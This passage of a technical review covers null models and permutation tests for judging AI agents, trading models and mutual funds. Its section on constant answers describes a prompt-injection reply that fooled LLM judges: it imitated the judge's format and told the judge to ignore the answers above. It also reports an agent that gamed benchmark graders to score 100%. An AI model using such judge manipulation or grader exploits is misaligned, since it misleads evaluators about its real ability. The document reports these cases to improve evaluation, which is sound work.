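A second contest, in late 2025, gave eight models four accounts each, with different rules for each account. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) reports that only six of the 32 accounts made money. The best model, Grok 4.20, gained 34.6% in the account where it could see its rivals' standings, but 12.1% across all four. Because the rules differed between accounts, either the rules or luck could explain the gap. Sina also points out that the first season did not compare the models' results with simply holding Bitcoin. Without that comparison, there is no way to separate the effect of a model's choices from the movement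 of coin prices.

Short contests are also sensitive to assumptions about how orders go through. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, had five language models and seven simple rules trade the same artificial prices for 12 steps. In one version, orders went through immediately at the closing price, and in another they went through one step later at a slightly worse price. In volatile markets with only two assets, the two versions' Sharpe ratio rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.21, so only about 60% of pairs stayed in the same order. In calm markets the correlation was 0.82, but both estimates are rough and their intervals overlap.

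Rankings by total return were steadier in the same volatile markets, with a correlation of 0.70. A one-step delay may barely change the final balance but can greatly change a standard deviation estimated from only 12 returns. Dividing by risk therefore made the ranking less reliable in this case. A rule that allocated money at random had a higher average Sharpe ratio than all five language models when orders went through immediately, but a lower one than all five with the delay. Xue draws no conclusion about trading skill from either ranking, since most of the policies' intervals overlap.

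## Choosing a no-skill model and testing against it

Comparing an agent with a random one, as Xue did, tests skill only if the two are alike in everything except how they choose. A trader may beat a simulated random trader by choosing well, but also by taking more risk, trading less often or picking from a better list of stocks. A p-value applies only to the null model that produced it, so its meaning depends on what that model holds fixed.

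| Null model | Question it answers | What could still explain a better score |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | Does the policy beat blind guessing? | A habit of giving the most common answer |
| Constant output | Does the score depend on the task at all? | A crude rule that uses one feature of the task |
| Simple rule | Does the policy add anything to an obvious method? | More attempts, compute or risk |
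| Shuffled labels | Is the score linked to the label, such as which agent produced it? | A difference in spread, not in average |
| Matched random choices | Did this particular choice help, with everything else the same? | Something the tester forgot to match |
| Same variance, no advantage | Could the spread alone have produced this score? | An exposure that raised the average |

A null model that leaves out an easy way to raise the score makes a policy look more skilled than it is. The malware questions in *CyberSOCEval* (2025) have nine options each, and an answer counts only if it contains exactly the right set. A guesser who first picks at random how many options to tick gets 0.63% of the questions right on average. One who always ticks a single option gets 4.3%, because 39% of the questions have just one right option. A model that scored 3% would do almost five times as well as the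 first guesser but worse than the second.

Always giving the most common answer often scores higher than guessing at random. If 80% of the right answers on a yes-or-no test are "no", tossing a coin scores 50% on average, while always answering "no" scores 80%. *Enhancing Student Performance Prediction In CS1 Via In-Class Coding* (2025) tried three baselines for predicting students' results. Guessing the most frequent result did best by a wide margin, so the paper compared its models with that baseline.

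Some benchmarks build the null model into the score. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline),

where the baseline is the score of uninformative answers and the ceiling is the score of perfect ones. An agent that delivers nothing therefore gets about zero. This corrects for the null model's average but not for its luck. In *Worse than Random* (2026), which tests methods for choosing the most useful columns of a dataset, the best and worst random choices differed by up to about 0.2 on one quality measure. A single random run is therefore a poor baseline, and testers need the mean and standard deviation of many.

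Shuffling can also produce too weak a null model if it destroys more structure than it should. Suppose a language model chooses between pairs of names, and a researcher wants to know whether it prefers names with a certain letter. Ten names have the letter and ten don't, which gives 100 comparisons between the groups. If every comparison were a coin toss, the share won by names with the letter would have a standard deviation of 5 points, and a share of 65% would be three standard deviations above chance. But a model with consistent preferences might favor a few of those names for other reasons, and each of them would then win most of its comparisons. If the researcher shuffles the whole ranking of names instead, the standard deviation is 13 points, and 65% is only about one standard deviation above chance. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026)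 shuffles the whole ranking in this way, using 25,000 random rankings.

If a scoring rule may reward variance, the null model should be an entrant with the same variance as the policy but no advantage over the baseline. The analyst shifts the policy's results so that their average equals the baseline's, resamples them and applies the scoring rule. Agent B, for example, averages 60 but scores about 67.5 when only the best of ten runs counts. If a baseline averages 60 and a developer's runs vary as much as B's, a best-of-ten score of 68 is no evidence of skill. For the plain average, *evalci* includes a similar test, which centres the differences between two models at zero before resampling. Studies of mutual funds use the same idea (see "Separating luck from skill across a whole field of agents").

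Matching random choices to the real ones, as Ross and Jackson Wang did for trades, takes the most work.

### Constant answers that beat real models

In 2024, several popular chat benchmarks used a language model as the judge. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a reference model, and the score was the share of comparisons won, adjusted for answer length. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program that gave the same reply to all 805 instructions.

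They first tried persuasive replies such as "Pick me!", which won less than 1% of the time. Had they stopped there, they would have concluded that constant outputs could not beat the benchmark. They then wrote a reply that imitated the format of the judge's prompt. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, a fake instruction, "Output nothing", and two empty answers. The judge compared these instead of the real answers, found no difference and chose by position. The team arranged the labels so that this choice favoured their program whichever order the answers appeared in.

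This reply scored 76.8%. Adding a meaningless prefix found by automated search raised the score to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The same method scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best real models scored 82.6 and 8.96. The search used public instructions from another dataset, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have stopped it.

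The experiment shows that these judges could reward an answer with no content, but it doesn't show that any real model had reached the top this way. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that several leading models, used as judges, still accepted some near-empty answers, though a judge retrained to resist them almost never did. In 2026, an agent built to exploit weaknesses in grading scored 100% on six agent benchmarks without solving any tasks (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*).

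The simplest constant output for an agent is to do nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In 38% of the tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty replies therefore scored 38%, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%. It is clearer to report possible and impossible tasks separately than to subtract 38 points from every score, because a real agent can fail the impossible tasks by acting when it shouldn't.

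The flaw was smaller in τ-bench's retail tasks, where *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that an empty run passed 5 of 115. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for new benchmarks includes baseline comparisons, and some developers now run them before release. *MultiVerse* (2026), which tests agents on tasks across several online services, reports that a do-nothing agent passes none of its 397 validation tasks.

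A null model can also show which parts of a score are too easy. *CogArena* (2026) has agents take part in psychology experiments, and its random agent presses valid keys at random. Random key presses passed some scoring criteria too often, so the developers tightened two, replaced one and dropped another. The random agent still averages a composite score of 31, partly because it always gets credit for finishing.

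### The best of several guessers

A developer who tries ten prompts and reports the best score has had ten chances to be lucky, but the usual random baseline gets only one. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, replace it with the expected best score of as many random guessers as there were prompts. If F(k) is the chance that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the expected best score of t independent guessers is

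(1/n) Σ k [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n. On 100 questions with two options each, this is 57.5% for ten guessers, compared with 50% for one.

The best of ten guessers will often score above 57.5%, because that figure is only the average of their best score. The p-value for a best score of x right answers is 1 − F(x − 1)^t, where F is the cumulative distribution of one guesser's score and t is the number of prompts tried. For 60 right answers out of 100, the p-value is 0.03 with one prompt and 0.25 with ten.

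Yauney and Mimno tested six small open models, compressed to make the tasks harder, on 16 sets of questions. They tried up to 200 choices of worked examples in the prompt and kept the best. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 (22%) it did not beat the stronger baseline. When they rechecked other researchers' published results, between 3% and 10% of the results that beat the ordinary baseline did not beat the stronger one. A stronger baseline changes little when models score far above chance, so it matters most for new and difficult tests.

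They also checked whether the baselines predicted success on new questions. The ordinary baseline was right slightly more often (82% of the time against 79%), mainly because it nearly always predicted success and 73% of the chosen prompts succeeded. A prompt that beat the stronger baseline was more likely to do well on new questions than one that beat only the ordinary baseline. The stronger baseline may be too strict, though, because it assumes independent guessers. Different prompts for the same model often produce the same answers, so the best score among 200 prompts is less inflated by luck than the best score among 200 guessers.

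To use this baseline, readers need to know how many prompts a developer tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 papers from a 2023 conference. Three reported the best score from several prompts, and only one of those three gave the number of evaluations. A year later, *CyberSOCEval* still calculated its baseline from a single guesser. The section "Correcting for repeated tries and for picking the winner" covers the wider problem.

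### Swapping two agents' results

Permutation tests go back at least to Ronald Fisher's 1935 account of a colleague who believed she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served them in random order. There are 70 ways to divide eight cups into two groups of four, so someone with no such ability would have a 1 in 70 chance of getting them all right.

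The same reasoning works for two agents that attempt the same tasks. Suppose both pass the same 40 of 100 tasks, both fail the same 30, and they disagree on the other 30. The first agent passes 20 of the disputed tasks and the second passes 10, so their scores are 60 and 50. If the agents were equally able, which of them passed each disputed task would be a matter of chance. The tester therefore swaps the two agents' results on each task with probability one half, recomputes the gap between their scores, and repeats this thousands of times.

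Swapping makes no difference on the 70 tasks where the agents agree. On the other 30 it produces gaps with an average of zero and a standard deviation of √30, or 5.5 tasks. About 10% of the shuffled gaps are at least ten tasks in one direction or the other, so the two-sided p-value is 0.10. If the first agent had won 21 of the 30, the p-value would have been 0.04. With pass-or-fail results there is no need to simulate, because the p-value comes directly from coin-toss probabilities:

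p = 2 × Σ C(30, k) / 2³⁰ = 0.099,

where k runs from 20 to 30 and C(30, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 30. This is the exact form of McNemar's test.

With graded results, swapping the two agents' scores on a task flips the sign of their difference. Twenty tasks allow about a million patterns of signs, and a computer can list them all. For more tasks, testers usually draw patterns at random. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) explains that the original arrangement should count as one of the draws, so the p-value is never zero. *Exact Paired-Permutation Testing for Structured Test Statistics* (Zmigrod, Vieira and Cotterell, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds the exact p-value for some common statistics. On one dataset, it was ten times faster than drawing 20,000 patterns.

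When tasks are related, the tester should swap each cluster of related tasks as a whole. If the 30 disputed tasks come in pairs that always go the same way, the 20–10 result counts as only 10–5, and the p-value rises from 0.10 to 0.30. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents set up software, has 14 families of related tasks, so there are 16,384 possible patterns of swaps. In the comparison of Gemini 3.6 Flash with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 24 of these patterns gave a gap at least as large as the real one, for a p-value of 0.0015. The p-value for Gemini 3.6 Flash against Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.59.

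The test cannot produce a small p-value when there are very few clusters. The extra training that Milletarì and Kundu studied raised the pass rate in all five simulated businesses, but five clusters allow only 32 patterns of signs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, however large the gains are.

The choice of unit also affects what the test can show. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares ways of picking a varied set of answers from a pool of model outputs. Two differences between methods were significant when swapping results by pool but not when swapping them by question. The test by pool shows only that the differences would probably reappear with new pools for the same questions, not that they would hold for new questions.

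Shuffling also works for more than two agents. *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks 13 models by the performance of their code, shuffles the model labels on the solutions and checks whether the real ratings are more spread out than the shuffled ones. This tests whether the models differ at all. Separate tests then compare each pair.

### When a difference in spread looks like a difference in ability

Shuffling assumes that the results are *exchangeable*, meaning that under the null model each result is equally likely to have come from either agent. This assumption fails when the two agents' results have the same average but different spreads.

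Agents A and B both solve 60 tasks per run on average, A with no variation and B with a standard deviation of 4.9. Suppose a tester has 100 runs of A and only 20 of B. Runs have no natural partners, so the tester pools all 120 totals, deals them at random into groups of 100 and 20, and recomputes the gap between the group averages. The true variance of the gap is

σ_A²/n_A + σ_B²/n_B,

where σ is now the standard deviation of an agent's run totals and n is its number of runs. But when the averages are equal, shuffling produces a variance of about

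σ_A²/n_B + σ_B²/n_A,

with the numbers of runs the wrong way round. Here the true variance is 24/20, or 1.2, and the shuffled one is 24/100, or 0.24. The shuffled gaps are less than half as spread out as they should be, so the test finds a "significant" difference more than a third of the time, not 5%. With 100 runs of B and 20 of A, the error reverses and the test misses real differences.

The test is in a sense right to reject, because A and B do have different distributions, but the rejection doesn't show that their averages differ. *Prepivoted permutation tests* (2021) notes that practitioners often misunderstand this point. It matters especially for high-variance policies, because an erratic agent with only a few runs can easily look significantly better or worse than a steady one. The erratic agent may even look significantly better when the steady one is slightly better.

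The remedy is to divide the gap by its standard error,

t = (mean_A − mean_B) / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

and to recalculate both in every shuffle, where s is the standard deviation within each group. Janssen (1997) proved that this works for averages, and Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, extended it to medians and many other statistics. The p-value is still exact if the two distributions are identical, and approximately right in large samples if only the averages are equal.

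Running both agents equally often also solves the problem for averages, since the two variance formulas then agree, but not for medians, which some leaderboards use. Chung and Romano simulated results from two bell curves with the same median but different spreads. With 401 results from each and a nominal error rate of 5%, the ordinary test wrongly rejected equal medians 22% of the time and the corrected test 5.3%. With only 13 results from one and 21 from the other, the correction barely helped, and both tests wrongly rejected about 15% of the time.

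Pairing the two agents' scores by task removes the problem if the differences are symmetric around zero when the agents' averages are equal. The spread of each agent's scores then doesn't matter, because the test uses only the differences. This symmetry always holds with one pass-or-fail attempt per task, since equal averages mean that when only one agent passes a task, it is equally likely to be either agent.

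The test is less safe with graded scores. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) treats symmetry as part of its null hypothesis, but two agents can have equal averages even when the differences between their scores aren't symmetric. Suppose one agent beats another by 4 points on 95% of tasks and loses by 76 on the rest. The average difference is zero, but a sample of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of including none of the large losses, and the p-value is then about two in a million. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that the test becomes reliable in large samples even without symmetry. When large losses are rare, though, the sample must be large enough to include a good number of them. In this example, the test still wrongly rejects about 12% of the time with 100 tasks.

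### Three null models for one set of trades

*Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) analyses nine months of daily Buy and Sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When the market had fallen over the previous month, 98% of Claude's calls were Buys, and 62.8% of its calls were right. The stocks rose over the next month 61.9% of the time, so Claude did better than a coin toss but about the same as a constant Buy. In calm markets, Claude was right 48.1% of the time, while a constant Buy would have been right 53.2% of the time.

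Zhang also tracked a portfolio that bought on a signal combining all three models and sold when DeepSeek issued a Sell. Its alpha against the Nasdaq-100 index was 51% a year, with a t-statistic of 2.00. Zhang tested the sales and the purchases separately to find the source of this alpha.

For the sales, the null model kept the dates and replaced each stock sold with a random one from that day's list. The stock fell over the next month after 58.5% of the 53 real sales with a known outcome, compared with an average of 51.4% for the random sales. The p-value was 0.16. Detecting a real advantage of that size 80% of the time would take roughly 300 independent sales.

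Zhang concludes that the sales show no timing skill, but this null model cannot test timing because the random sales happen on the same dates as the real ones. It tests only the choice of which stocks to sell. A timing test would keep the stocks and draw the dates at random. The random sales also include stocks that were not in the portfolio. If the portfolio's stocks were well chosen, they were less likely to fall than the others, which would make the real sales look worse than random ones.

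For the purchases, Zhang built 2,000 placebo portfolios that kept the real dates, amounts and sales but changed the stocks. One version drew a new random stock for every purchase. The other drew one random replacement for each real stock and used it throughout, so the placebo was as concentrated as the real portfolio.

| Placebo | Median alpha | 95th percentile | p-value of the real +51% |
|---|---|---|---|
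| New random stock for each purchase | +13% | +32% | 0.001 |
| One random stock for each real stock | +12% | +40% | 0.010 |

The p-value is ten times smaller with the weaker null model. The real portfolio made $4.99 million, but two chipmakers, Micron and AMD, made $5.24 million and the rest lost money overall. The weaker null model draws a new stock for every purchase, which spreads the money more widely, so its placebos rarely depend so heavily on one or two stocks. About a quarter of the portfolio's alpha required no stock-picking skill, since the median placebo earned 12% a year.

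Even the p-value of 0.010 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang developed the trading rules on the same data and tried at least eight versions. Multiplying the p-value by eight, as a rough correction, gives 0.08. The placebos also sell on dates that DeepSeek chose for other stocks, so the test counts any benefit from well-timed sales as stock-picking skill. The 22 purchases made after Zhang had settled the rules had an alpha of 20% a year, against a placebo median of −1%, with a p-value of 0.28. That is too few purchases to confirm or rule out stock-picking skill.

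## Separating luck from skill across a whole field of agents

The tests so far compare one agent with a null model or two agents with each other. In a field of a hundred agents with no skill, the luckiest will typically have a p-value of about 0.01, so the leader's p-value is weak evidence of skill. Fund researchers, who study thousands of managers, simulate a whole field without skill and compare it with the real one. If the top real funds did better than the top simulated ones, some managers probably have skill, even if nobody can tell which.

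### The fund bootstrap step by step

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues (2005), in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?*, developed this method, and Fama and French later changed it. The shared steps are:

1. Estimate each fund's alpha with the usual regression, and divide it by its standard error to get a t-statistic.
2. Subtract the estimated alpha from the fund's return in every month. The fund keeps its exposures and its ups and downs, but its alpha is now exactly zero.
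3. Draw months at random, with replacement, to build an artificial history.
4. Estimate the alphas and t-statistics again. They are no longer zero, because some draws contain more good months than others.
5. Sort the simulated t-statistics and record percentiles such as the 95th and 99th.
6. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often each simulated percentile is below the real one.

If the real 95th percentile is higher than the simulated one in 99% of the simulations, luck alone would rarely produce so many good results.

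The sorting uses t-statistics because funds with short, noisy records can easily show high raw alphas by luck. Suppose one fund has existed for 12 months and its unexplained return has a standard deviation of 6 points a month. Its yearly alpha has a standard error of 12 × 6/√12, or about 21 points, so even without skill it has a 32% chance of showing an alpha above 10%. A steadier fund with a 20-year record and a standard deviation of 2 points a month has a standard error of only 1.5 points. A ranking by raw alpha would put many funds of the first kind above a steady fund with an alpha of 4%, in both the simulations and the real data. A ranking by t-statistic puts the steady fund, with a t-statistic of 2.6, well ahead of a new fund with an alpha of 10% and a t-statistic of 0.5.

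The simulation is needed because textbook p-values assume that luck follows a bell curve. Kosowski and colleagues rejected that assumption for 48% of their funds. The fund a tenth of the way down their ranking had a t-statistic of 1.36. Its textbook p-value was about 9%, but its p-value was 25% when compared with funds at the same rank in the simulations.

### Few funds earn back their costs

Kosowski and colleagues studied 1,788 US stock funds that had at least 60 months of returns between 1975 and 2002. They estimated from 1,000 simulations that nine funds would show an alpha above 10% a year after costs by luck alone, but 29 did. They concluded that a sizable minority of managers pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, although such managers became scarcer after 1990.

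Fama and French reached a gloomier conclusion from 3,156 funds over the 273 months from January 1984 to September 2006. They ran 10,000 simulations, with these results for a regression on three exposures (the market, company size, and cheap against expensive stocks):

| Percentile of funds | Average t with zero alpha | Real t after costs (simulations below it) | Real t before fees (simulations below it) |
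|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −1.32 | −2.34 (0.05%) | −1.72 (6%) |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 (0.04%) | −0.06 (39%) |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 (8%) | 1.59 (90%) |
| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 (31%) | 2.04 (92%) |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 (57%) | 3.03 (97%) |

After costs, an alpha of zero means that a manager has just enough skill to earn the costs back. Most managers clearly have less skill than that. Even the funds around the 90th percentile, which beat their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year, did worse than the same percentile in 92% of the simulations, which assume that every manager has just enough skill to cover costs. Only the top 2% or 3% did about as well as their simulated counterparts. When Fama and French added a fourth exposure, to recent winners, even the 99th percentile fell slightly below the simulated average.

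Before fees, both tails are wider than luck alone would make them, so there are good managers and bad ones. To estimate how much they differ, Fama and French gave each simulated fund a true alpha drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and varied the curve's width. A standard deviation of about 1.25% a year best reproduced the real tails, and anything below 0.75% or above 1.75% fitted poorly. At 1.25%, about one fund in six has a true alpha above 1.25% a year before fees, and about one in 43 has one above 2.5%.

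A typical fund's alpha has a standard error of 3.4% a year, almost three times the estimated spread of skill. One fund's record is therefore weak evidence of its manager's skill, but 3,156 funds together are enough to estimate the spread fairly well. Identifying the skilled managers is still not possible, because the funds near the top also include those of lucky managers whose true alpha after costs is negative. Fama and French expected the top 3% of past winners to do no better in future than cheap index funds.

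### Why the two studies disagree

The main difference in method is in step 3. Kosowski and colleagues' main version draws each fund's luck separately and keeps the market's history fixed. Fama and French draw the same months for every fund and for the market. Fama and French also included younger funds and studied a later period. Their results at the 95th percentile, after costs and with four exposures, make it possible to change one thing at a time:

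| How luck is drawn | Funds included | Period | Simulations below the real 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately for each fund | At least 60 months | 1975–2002 | Over 99% |
| Same months for all | At least 60 months | 1975–2002 | 82% |
| Same months for all | At least 8 months, over $5 million | 1975–2002 | 68% |
| Same months for all | At least 8 months, over $5 million | 1984–2006 | 24% |

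Drawing the same months for every fund matters because funds own many of the same stocks, so they tend to be lucky at the same time. Suppose 1,000 funds have no skill, and the luck of any two has a correlation of 0.05. If an analyst draws each fund's luck separately, the 95th percentile of the t-statistics averages 1.64 across simulations, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An observed 95th percentile of 1.80 then has a p-value of about 0.01. Drawing the same months for every fund preserves the correlation, which raises the standard deviation to about 0.23 and the p-value to about 0.20.

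Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, tested both methods on artificial fields built from real fund returns, choosing which funds had skill. When no fund had skill, Kosowski and colleagues' method should have given a false positive 5% of the time. It gave one 8.5% of the time when the test used the best fund and 23.2% of the time when it used the 90th percentile.

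Fama and French's method had the opposite fault of missing real skill. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds a true alpha three-quarters as large as the standard deviation of their unexplained returns. Even when allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method detected that any funds had skill at most 15% of the time.

This happens because the simulation draws the same months for every fund. A fund with 23 months of returns appears in anywhere from 11 to about 42 of the drawn months. Fama and French expected the funds drawn too often to balance those drawn too rarely, but losing months raises the extreme t-statistics more than gaining months lowers them. In a regression with four exposures, a fund without skill has a 1% chance of a t-statistic above 2.54 if it has 24 months of data. That cut-off rises to 3.00 with 12 months but falls only to 2.45 with 36. The simulated fields therefore contain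 too many very large t-statistics, and the best real funds don't stand out from them.

Harvey and Liu offer two repairs, both of which still draw the same months for all funds:

- The simpler repair keeps only funds with at least 60 months of returns. False alarms stay near the permitted rate, but the field loses its young funds and those that closed early, which may have been worse than the rest.
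- The other keeps funds with at least 12 months, but drops a fund from any simulation in which its t-statistic is implausible. To set the limits, they first resample the fund's own months and find the middle half of its t-statistics. They then drop any value that lies more than twice the width of that range beyond either end. On average, this removes about 15 of 2,876 funds per simulation.

With these repairs, the evidence for skilled managers falls between that of the two original studies. The tests are still weak, so failing to find skill is poor evidence that no manager has it. With the 60-month rule and the same 5% of skilled funds, the test based on the best fund detected skill only 22% of the time. The best skilled fund in those fields averaged a t-statistic of 2.94, and the luckiest unskilled fund averaged 2.65.

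On some data, the choice of method hardly matters. *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance* (Blake, Caulfield and colleagues, 2017) applied both original methods to the same UK stock funds from 1998 to 2008. Under both methods, the average manager could not beat the benchmark after fees. Before fees, 95% of managers showed no outperformance under the first method and 100% showed none under the second.

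Changing how months are drawn cannot fix a regression that omits an exposure. When Fama and French adjusted only for the market, the real 95th percentile after costs exceeded the simulated one in 97% of the simulations, which looks like strong evidence of skill. Adding the exposures to company size and cheap stocks cut this to 31%. Zhang and Yan (2017), in *A skeptical appraisal of the bootstrap approach in fund performance evaluation*, simulated 2,000 funds with known alphas and also found that omitting an exposure was an especially serious problem. They recommend checking whether the real alphas vary more than they would by luck alone, as Cochrane does in the first section.

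### Counting the lucky funds

The bootstrap tests whether anyone in the field has skill. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, instead estimate how many do. If a fund's true alpha is zero, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If its true alpha is far from zero, its p-value should be close to 0. Nearly all p-values above some cut-off λ should then belong to zero-alpha funds, so the share of such funds among N is about

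π₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / (N(1 − λ)).

Suppose 380 of 1,000 funds have p-values above 0.5. Zero-alpha funds should have as many p-values below 0.5 as above it, so about 760 of the funds have zero alpha. At a 10% significance level, 5% of these, or 38, would have a significantly positive alpha by luck. If 44 funds have significantly positive alphas, about six are skilled and the other 38 are lucky.

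For US stock funds from 1975 to 2006, this method estimated that 75.4% had zero alpha after costs, 24% had negative alpha and only 0.6% had positive alpha.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, showed that the estimate of zero-alpha funds is probably much too high. Fund returns are so noisy that many funds with truly positive or negative alpha also have large p-values. In their simulations, the method counted 65% of funds with a true alpha of plus or minus 2% a year as having zero alpha, and 90% of those with alphas of 1%. With records of realistic length, it missed 30% of funds even at 3.5%.

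They also point out that the published results are inconsistent with each other. Expenses average about 1% a year, so a fund with zero alpha after expenses must have a positive alpha before them. If 75% of funds have zero alpha after expenses, at least 75% should have positive alphas before expenses, but the method finds only 10%.

Adding more funds does not help sort them into skilled and unskilled, because each fund's p-value is as noisy as before. Longer records help, but even 200 years of returns might not be enough. Fama and French's estimate benefits from more funds because it measures how widely skill varies instead of classifying each fund. Its weakness is the assumption that true alphas follow a bell curve.

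### A version for agents and tasks

No AI leaderboard appears to have published the full fund procedure, so the version here is a proposal. Several papers use parts of the fund procedure. *SOTA or Luck?* uses the same resampled tasks for every model, which preserves any tendency for models to fail on the same tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, it puts 13 of 173 entries in the leading group. But it keeps the measured differences between models instead of setting their skill to zero, because it is meant to measure how stable each model's rank is.

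Others shuffle the agents' names, as *PerfArena* does. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) shuffled them within each task on AgentRewardBench. The largest real gap between two agents was 14.9 points, while in 95% of the shuffles the largest gap was below 7.3 points. This is good evidence that the agents differ, but a shuffle cannot show whether any of them beats an outside baseline.

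*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared language models and people as forecasters of how 30 ventures would do. It resampled the ventures, used the same resamples for every forecaster, and tested every pair of forecasters for a difference. Of the 253 pairs, 96 differed significantly at the 10% level, whereas luck would produce about 25 if all the forecasters were equally good. The field therefore contains real differences in skill, but the leaders were too close to separate, with a p-value of 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.

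For the fund procedure, tasks take the place of months, and an agent's advantage over a baseline takes the place of its return. Let Y be agent j's score on task i, averaged over its runs, and let b be the baseline's score on the same task. The advantage is

d_ij = Y_ij − b_i,

and the agent's t-statistic is its average advantage divided by the standard error. The tester subtracts each agent's average advantage from its results, so that every agent is exactly as good as the baseline. Each simulation then draws *n* tasks with replacement from the original *n*, uses the same draw for all agents, and recalculates and sorts the t-statistics.

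As in any bootstrap over tasks, repeated runs of the same task are resampled together, and so are related tasks. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026), for example, averaged the five attempts at each of its 30 tasks before resampling. Resampling runs within each task is unnecessary because the task averages already reflect luck in the individual runs.

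T-statistics are better than raw advantages even when every agent attempts every task and none has a short record. An agent whose advantage varies widely from task to task has a larger standard error, so it needs a larger average advantage to reach the same t-statistic.

### Twenty agents and one reference

Suppose 20 agents and a reference agent attempt the same 100 tasks. The reference solves 50, and each of the 20 gets a different result from it on 30 tasks. The best agent solves 24 tasks that the reference fails and fails six that the reference solves, so it scores 68. Its average advantage is 0.18 per task with a standard error of 0.052, for a t-statistic of 3.5. The agents in the middle of the ranking score 56 and the last one scores 48.

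A real analysis would simulate the no-skill field, but a bell-curve approximation is enough here. If all the agents, including the reference, are equally similar to one another, the advantages of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, because the tester subtracts the same reference score from both. The results are then approximately:

| Place | Score | t-statistic | Average t with no skill | No-skill fields at least as high |
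|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 68 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 0.4% |
| Middle | 56 | 1.1 | 0 | 7% |
| Last | 48 | −0.4 | −1.3 | 12% |

Luck is unlikely to explain the leader's result, so at least one agent is probably better than the reference. The leader's 18-point lead is still likely to be an overestimate (see "Correcting for repeated tries and for picking the winner"). The evidence that most agents are better is much weaker, even though the middle of the field is 6 points ahead, because the reference may have had bad luck with these tasks, which would make all 20 agents look good by comparison.

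If the tester had drawn tasks separately for each agent, the p-value for the middle of the field would have been about 0.003% instead of 7%. The leader's p-value would have been 0.5%, almost unchanged. Separate draws therefore distort claims about the field as a whole more than claims about the leader.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers' method would be unreliable here too. Even with 500 tasks, the gap between two agents can have a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the method would count about 70% of agents with a true lead of 2 points as no better than the reference. With only 20 agents, the count would also be very rough.

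### What breaks in the translation

Scores near 100% can stop the test from finding skill in any agent. Suppose the baseline is a fixed target of 90% and one agent solves 98 of 100 tasks. About 13% of resamples will contain neither of its two failures. In those resamples its results don't vary, so its standard error is zero and its simulated t-statistic is infinite. The highest t-statistic in the no-skill field is therefore infinite in at least 13% of the simulations, and no real agent can be significant at the 5% level, however good it is. Scores near zero cause the same problem at the bottom of the field. The tester could drop implausible t-statistics, as Harvey and Liu do, or remove the extreme agents and give them an exact binomial test.

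Missing tasks cause the same problem that young funds caused for Fama and French. An agent with results on only 20 of 100 tasks will usually have between 12 and 28 results in a simulation, and the simulations where it has few results produce too many large t-statistics. Comparing agents only on tasks that all of them completed avoids this problem, but those tasks may be easier than the rest.

Many leaderboard entries are the same base model with different prompts and tools. Drawing the same tasks for all agents in the simulation preserves their shared luck, so the p-values account for it. But a count of the agents near the top can still mislead. If 12 of 20 agents use one model and the tasks happen to suit it, all 12 may rise together, which is closer to one lucky result than to twelve.

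Shared models also distort a baseline based on the field's average score. Suppose those 12 agents are truly 5 points better than the other eight. They raise the average by 3 points, so they appear to be only 2 points above average, while the others appear to be 3 points below it. Averaging scores within each base model first, and then across models, gives every model equal weight in the baseline, however many agents use it.

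Even a well-weighted average of agents' scores doesn't mark the absence of skill the way zero alpha does for funds. Before costs, investors as a group earn the market's return, so active investors can beat the market only at other active investors' expense. Fama and French could therefore treat zero alpha as the natural result of having no skill. Agents don't take points from one another, so all 20 could be excellent or all could be useless. Comparing them with their own average can show only that they differ, and an unchanged agent will seem to get worse as stronger ones join.

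To find out whether any agent is good enough to use, the tester needs a baseline from outside the field, such as a simple rule or people doing the same tasks. The baseline needs to have the same number of attempts and the same tools as the agents.

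## Correcting for repeated tries and for picking the winner

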